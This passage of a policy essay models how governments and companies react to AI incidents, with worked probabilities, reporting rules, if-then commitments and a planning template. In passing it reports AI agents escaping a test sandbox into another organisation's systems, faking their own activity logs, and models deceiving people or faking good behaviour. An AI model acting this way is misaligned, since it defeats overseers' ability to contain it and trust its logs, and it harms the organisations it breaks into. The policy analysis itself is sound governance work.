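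Legislative delay is the easiest omission to correct. In Gans's two-period example, if the law that makes people stop using AI took a whole period to pass, they would keep using it during the second period even if they could stop immediately. Adoption would then be in effect irreversible, and with a 35 percent chance of harm, the best initial adoption would fall from 100 to 46 percent. Whether adoption is reversible therefore depends on how quickly legislation passes as well as on the technology.

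As adoption of an AI system spreads, lobbying makes it harder to reverse. Once hospitals, armies and millions of workers rely on the system, they have reasons to oppose a ban, and its developer has more money to help them fight it. Acemoglu and Lensman hold η constant, but lobbying would make it rise with adoption, which would strengthen their case for starting slowly.

Elections create a different problem, because forty years of gradual adoption would span ten American presidential terms, and each new president could have different beliefs about the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator in their model would not want to abandon its own policy, but a successor with other priorities might. Countries also have a reason to let others take the risks of learning. Gans notes that when each country can learn from the rest, they will probably learn too little overall.

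For AI safety, the most serious omission from these models is a harm that nobody can learn from. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, disaster costs the affected sectors between one and five times their output, and the economy continues. Gans's planner benefits from discovering harm because the planner can act on it in a second period, but discovering a harm that causes human extinction is worth nothing. Even with a 1 percent chance of harm, full adoption in the two-period example is worthwhile only if the damage is less than about 190 times the benefit from one period of use. Few people would value humanity's survival that low, so anyone arguing for learning by use has to show first that the first failure would be survivable.

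## How to write policy reactions into a safety plan

Economic models show what an ideal regulator would do, but a safety plan has to allow for real governments, which may act late, badly or not at all. A small model can combine incidents, responses and delays into a single probability. The inputs below are illustrative, and a planner should replace them with better ones.

### Five inputs

Suppose that h serious AI incidents become public each year, and that each has a probability p of producing a binding rule. The rule takes effect L years after the incident and helps with probability q. T is the number of years left before rules can no longer make a difference. As long as T is greater than L, the chance that a helpful rule is in force in time is

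q × (1 − e^(−hp(T−L)))

For example, let h be 2, p 0.15, L 1.5, q 0.6 and T 3. Two incidents a year, each with a 15 percent chance of leading to a rule, produce an average of 0.3 rules a year. A rule needs 18 months to take effect, so only incidents in the first 18 months can lead to one within the three years. Those incidents produce 0.45 rules on average. If they happen at random and independently, the chance of getting no rule is e^(−0.45), or about 0.64, which leaves a 0.36 chance of at least one. Multiplying by q gives about 0.22.

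| Change to the example | Chance of a helpful rule in time |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22 |
| The lag L falls from 1.5 years to 0.5 | 0.32 |
| The time left T falls from 3 years to 2 | 0.08 |
| The response probability p doubles to 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Incidents h halve to one a year | 0.12 |
| The share of helpful rules q rises to 0.8 | 0.29 |

The chance of getting a rule in time depends only on the gap between T and L, so drafting work that saves a year helps as much as a year's delay in AI progress. If T falls to 1.5 years, the chance is zero, however shocking the incidents are.

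The formula counts only the first binding rule, because legislators seldom return to a subject soon after acting on it. If every rule had its own chance of helping, the result would be slightly higher, at 0.24. The formula also leaves out laws that would have passed without an incident, so p should include only the rules that incidents cause. Statistical studies of disasters suggest starting with a low figure.

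Serious incidents are hard to count. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites 362 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, compared with 233 for 2024. Few of these would prompt a legislature to act, and an h of 2 would include only about one in 180 of the 2025 entries. If serious incidents increased at the same rate as database entries, the chance in the example would rise from 0.22 to 0.28.

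A planner should run the model separately for company measures, national laws and treaties. OpenAI paused some of its training four weeks after admitting the Hugging Face breach, so the planner might set p to 0.7 and L to one month for company measures. With those values, the chance of at least one such measure within three years is about 98 percent. The planner also has to estimate how long a voluntary measure will last.

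### Adding misfires

In the example, 40 percent of rules fail to help. Suppose 25 percent of all rules target the wrong cause and change little, while 15 percent make the danger worse, perhaps by replacing a strict state law with a weak federal one. After three years, there is a 64 percent chance that no rule is in force, a 22 percent chance of a helpful one, a 9 percent chance of a useless one and a 5 percent chance of a harmful one.

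If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent with no rule or a useless one, 14 percent with a helpful one and 26 percent with a harmful one, policy reactions lower the overall chance from 20 percent to about 19. A plan that assumed a helpful rule would put the chance at 14 percent.

If preparation lets legislators cut the lag to six months without making the rules worse, this benefit increases from 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points. But if they save that year by skipping hearings and expert advice, the share of helpful rules might fall to 45 percent and the share of harmful ones rise to 30 percent, which would reduce the benefit to about half a percentage point.

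### When incidents affect each other

The formula assumes that incidents are independent. But in July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began the search that uncovered its own break-ins, so one disclosure probably led to others. Politicians may react to several disclosures within two weeks as if they were one event.

Incidents in the same country also face the same government. Suppose p is 0.28 under a receptive government and 0.02 under a hostile one, and the planner thinks each is equally likely. The average p is still 0.15, but the chance of a helpful rule falls from 0.22 to 0.19 because a hostile government ignores nearly every incident and a receptive one may need only one incident to act.

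The planner should then lower the forecast after each incident that leads to no rule. After three such incidents, the probability that the government is receptive falls from 50 to 28 percent, and the average p for the next incident falls to about 0.09. A planner who kept using 0.15 would overestimate the chance of a rule from a government that had already shown little interest in making one. An election could justify raising the estimate again.

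The remaining time, T, and the number of incidents are also linked, because faster AI progress leaves less time and probably brings more incidents. If T fell from three years to two, incidents would have to become three times as frequent to keep the chance at 0.22.

### How a plan changes its own odds

Planners can influence most of these inputs. Disclosing an incident or safely demonstrating a dangerous ability can raise p by giving officials something concrete to react to. Drafting a rule and finding a sponsor before an incident can reduce L. If the draft addresses the most likely causes, it may also raise q.

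Better safety lowers h, which makes a helpful rule less likely. This doesn't justify tolerating incidents, because the plan is meant to prevent a catastrophe and a law is only one way to do that. But a company that halves its own incidents should expect less help from legislators and should not assume that its careless rivals will soon face stricter rules.

Punishing companies for incidents can backfire by discouraging disclosure. Suppose companies have 2.5 serious incidents a year and disclose 80 percent of them, so the public hears of two. If the threat of heavy fines cuts disclosure to 40 percent, the public hears of one. Each disclosed incident would then have to be about twice as likely to produce a rule to keep the yearly chance of a new rule the same. Fining companies for hiding incidents avoids this problem better than fining them for having incidents, provided that someone can find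 out what they hid.

### Who has to report what

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident, which covers deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and violations of fundamental rights.

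A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, adds reporting deadlines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The longest deadline is 15 days. Companies must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

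OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. Herbosch argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Act covered this incident but might not cover future ones. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers this kind of testing (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), so the reports it already had evidently lacked some of the information it wanted.

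California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But in August a state official told legislators that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

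The law mostly covers incidents that have already caused harm, such as a loss of control that results in death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It also covers some cases in which a model dangerously deceives its developer, and OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. But it excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running, as KQED explains in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. California's reporting rule therefore did not apply to the most prominent AI accident of the year, even though it was already in force.

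State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local it would have put California's AI policy about two years ahead, longer than the whole response lag in the example above. OpenAI had opposed the bill, but after the breach it asked the state to strengthen SB 53. Both Wiener and the former employee were judging SB 1047 in hindsight, and nobody can be sure how regulators would have applied it.

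SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. This secrecy may make companies more willing to report, and officials can still learn from the reports, but a confidential report cannot change public opinion, so it does less to raise p. The law also gives companies some reason not to hide what they find. It protects employees who reveal violations and forbids large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks, as Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

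Public records suggest that outsiders discover most AI failures. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used automated text analysis to study 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 and found that journalists, users and other outsiders detected 95 percent of them. It found no evidence of a formal report for 83 percent of the cases serious enough to fall under the EU's reporting rule for high-risk systems.

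Both figures probably make companies look worse than they are. The database may miss incidents that a company finds and fixes quietly, and it won't include confidential reports to regulators. Many of the incidents happened before the EU adopted the Act in 2024. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that lawmakers have postponed the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027. The study is better evidence that the public cannot see what companies report than that companies are breaking the law.

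### Which incidents should set off a response

Regulators who receive reports also need to know which ones are urgent. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. An assessor checks whether AI was a cause, whether the incident falls within the rules' scope, whether it is on a short list that always triggers escalation, and whether it shares a cause with earlier incidents. The other four criteria are the type and severity of harm, its spread across borders, whether it is reversible, and whether the incident was a near miss that revealed a wider weakness.

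Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten cases. Five warranted escalation, including the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude Code. Two warranted a lower-level alert, including one in which a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The criteria ruled out the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin in which AI's role was unconfirmed.

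The tests showed that some laws can miss serious harm when it is spread across many incidents. At the peak, people were using the chatbot Grok to make about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. A regulator judging each image separately might never find a serious incident, although the total harm was severe. European financial rules handle a similar problem by requiring banks to add together computer failures that share a cause, but SB 53 has no such provision.

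Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking, so a response triggered by the existence of such users would always be in effect. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal level and reacting when the number rises well above it, as banks do with fraud. Companies would have to agree on what to count, and they have not done so.

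The Hugging Face breach is a useful test of the criteria because it happened after Gomez and colleagues finished assessing the rules in April 2026. Their automatic triggers include a developer losing control of its system, even if nobody has been hurt. The breach would clearly qualify, and the agents' unauthorised internet access in late May, more than a month earlier, arguably would too.

That is only one success. The ten original cases are a weak test because the people who designed the criteria also applied them, and other assessors might classify the same incidents differently. The criteria also cannot help if nobody sends the report. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers usually see a danger first and have the least reason to tell anyone.

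Few countries have rules that would work this way. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. The jurisdictions' bans were nearly four times as likely to address what a person does with AI as what a system can do, so officials often can't act until someone misuses AI.

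### Promises triggered by a capability

An if-then commitment can take effect before any incident. Under such a commitment, if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay development or release until they are ready. Karnofsky explains the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) and calls the capability a tripwire.

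His main example is a model that could guide someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. The tripwire might be that the model gives a person with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, a better than 10 percent chance of success. A developer whose model reached this tripwire could release it only if determined users reliably failed to get such help from it. The developer would also have to store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If it could do neither, it should not keep the model.

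Nobody can test this directly, because the test would involve making a weapon. Researchers can instead give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, or start with written questions that are much easier than the real task. A model that fails the easy questions is probably far from the tripwire. A cautious developer would act when a model came close, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model than the testers did.

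In the model, a commitment of this kind replaces p with the probability that the company keeps its promise, and reduces L to almost nothing. The commitment can also be a compromise, because people who expect the capability soon get protections, while people who think it will never arrive expect to pay only for some tests.

The record so far is a reason to keep that probability well below one. KQED reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause at certain limits. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers what commitments people might have written in 2020, and suggests that one trigger for a pause could have been an AI that seems to deceive people or fake good behaviour. Models have since done so without causing a general pause. No company broke that commitment, since nobody had signed it,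 but the example shows how easily people get used to something that would once have alarmed them.

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough, and he thought regulation would eventually have to replace them. Companies may adopt escape clauses that release them if a less careful rival gets close to building a stronger model. He also thought the method suited sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

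Governments could make commitments of the same kind. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, quotes a proposal by several prominent researchers for a blueprint that "maps different conditions that may arise in society" to possible policies. The conditions would include demonstrated harms as well as capabilities. With such a blueprint, a government would write its own reaction function, and outsiders could check whether the government followed it.

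### Emergency powers and treaties drafted in advance

Legislatures can also authorise emergency measures in advance. Chatham House recommends powers that take effect automatically when specified conditions are met. Officials could then demand data from a company, temporarily restrict an AI system and contact other governments through channels they had already agreed on. Courts and transparency rules would limit these powers.

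Choosing the trigger's conditions is difficult. If real emergencies happen once a decade and the trigger goes off wrongly twice a year, officials will face 20 false alarms for every real emergency and will probably start ignoring the trigger. Requiring a technical team to confirm the facts within a day would prevent some false alarms without adding much delay.

An emergency order can also give lawmakers more time to pass a proper law. If it stopped every leading developer for six months, T would rise from 3 years to 3.5, and the chance of a helpful rule would rise from 0.22 to 0.27. An order that stopped only one country's companies might not change T at all.

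China has gone further than most countries in treating AI as a possible emergency. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidelines for AI services follow the same four phases the country uses for other disasters: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues argue that if-then commitments would fit the first two phases well, because a developer would name its tripwires in advance and then keep testing for them. They also note that existing Chinese rules deal mainly with content and ordinary security, so the emergency system barely addresses catastrophic capabilities yet.

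For international agreements, Chatham House recommends preparing drafts that governments can use when the politics change. American officials had a complete draft for phasing down HFCs, a group of refrigerant gases, years before governments agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016. A draft AI treaty would need a fixed core of government obligations and optional parts that governments could match to the crisis. It should also rely on existing bodies for enforcement where possible.

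Countries could also sign a treaty now and let it take effect later. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024) suggests that they agree to stop dangerous development when AI comes too close to escaping human control, and that national AI safety institutes decide when that is. One reader complained that this leaves the crucial details for later. The complaint is fair, because a treaty will be of little use in a crisis if its members disagree about whether it has taken effect. Still, governments might settle some of the technical questions more easily before anyone knows whose company the treaty would stop.

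Political conditions for a treaty improved slightly in late 2026. Uuk describes a renewed European push for a global pact after the American midterm elections, and a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. Neither is a binding agreement, so a planner should still give treaties a much lower p than national laws. A draft treaty is still worth preparing, because it takes little work and would help if a treaty became possible.

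### Are the forecasts good enough to use?

This model needs several political forecasts, and such forecasts are often poor. If p could be between 0.05 and 0.30 and L between six months and two and a half years, the chance that a helpful rule arrives in time ranges from 3 to 47 percent. A company should not decide how much safety work to do by picking a number from that range.

But some decisions do not need a precise forecast. Cutting the lag from 18 months to six adds about 5 percentage points if p is 0.05, 10 points if it is 0.15 and 11 points if it is 0.30. Preparing a draft is worthwhile in all three cases if it takes little effort. A planner who thinks T is shorter than L can also conclude, without estimating p, that new laws will not help.

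Leaving politics out of a plan is also a forecast, so it doesn't avoid the problem. Writing p down at least lets other people challenge it. A planner who records a forecast after every serious incident will also find out within a few years whether the forecasts are any good. The direction of a reaction will probably remain harder to predict than whether one happens, so q needs an especially wide range.

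### Complacency

A company that expects the law to restrain its rivals may use up its lead too early, and researchers who expect a warning may put off work they could do now. This is a serious danger, particularly since people can start to treat 0.22 as a promise after seeing it in enough presentations. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, told Mission Local that national security officials plan before an attack because planning improves the response.

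One precaution is to require that the plan be acceptable even if no government reacts. The company should count on a rule only after it takes effect, and should not relax its protections because a bill looks likely to pass. A plan that works only if a helpful law arrives has a 78 percent chance of failing in the example, and the company should disclose this at the start of the plan.

Planning for policy reactions can also reduce complacency by showing how much has to go right. Someone who vaguely expects governments to act after a disaster may not have considered how long that would take or that the response could be misguided. It is an open question whether this kind of planning makes people more careful, and a company could find out by asking its staff for their estimates before and after the exercise.

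### Manipulation

Preparing to use a disaster can seem cynical, because frightened or grieving people may accept rules they would otherwise reject. In the model, the chance of a law rises with h, so anyone whose only goal was a law would have a reason to welcome, exaggerate or even cause accidents.

It is legitimate for campaigners to prepare for an incident before it happens. Air-safety investigators study crashes to prevent more of them, and few people would object to their having equipment and procedures ready. Preparation becomes manipulative when campaigners mislead people about what happened or use the event to pass an unrelated measure. In the earlier example of the poisoned water supply, a union that promoted its staffing bill as the remedy would be misleading people if it knew that a human operator would have seen only falsified readings.

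Planners can guard against this by publishing their proposals before an incident, when people have time to criticise them. After an incident, they should say which part of it the proposal would have prevented, even if the answer is none. If researchers told a model to escape in a demonstration, as they did with Mythos Preview, they should say so in the first sentence of any account, because otherwise the model would seem to have tried to escape without being told to. An expiry date on a law, as Romano recommended for finance, would also give people a chance to reconsider it after the fear has passed.

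These precautions may reduce influence, since an exaggerated story can spread faster than an accurate one. But officials who discover the exaggeration will be less likely to believe the next warning, so p may fall when it matters most.

### A one-page template

A planner can fill in one copy of this template for each kind of incident. The example is an escape like the one in July 2026, and its numbers are again invented.

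| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An event that outsiders could confirm | An AI agent leaves its test environment and enters another organisation's systems, even if it does no damage |
| Expected reaction | Separate probabilities for companies, national laws and treaties | The developer pauses some training: 70%. A binding national rule: 15%. A treaty: 1% |
| Lag | Time until practical effect, with and without preparation | Pause: one month. National rule: 18 months, or six with a ready draft |
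| Misfire | The likeliest bad rules and their share of all rules | A kill switch that officials don't know when to use: 25%. A weak federal law that cancels stricter state reporting rules: 15% |
| Prepared action | What is ready, who will use it and when | A short bill that extends incident reporting to internal tests, with a sponsor who has agreed to introduce it within a week. A named manager who can stop the company's own tests the same day |
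| If nothing happens | A review date, a new forecast and a course of action that needs no new law | After six months without a committee vote, lower p to 0.10. Keep the company's own limits on testing, and plan the rest of the year as if rivals will never have to wait |
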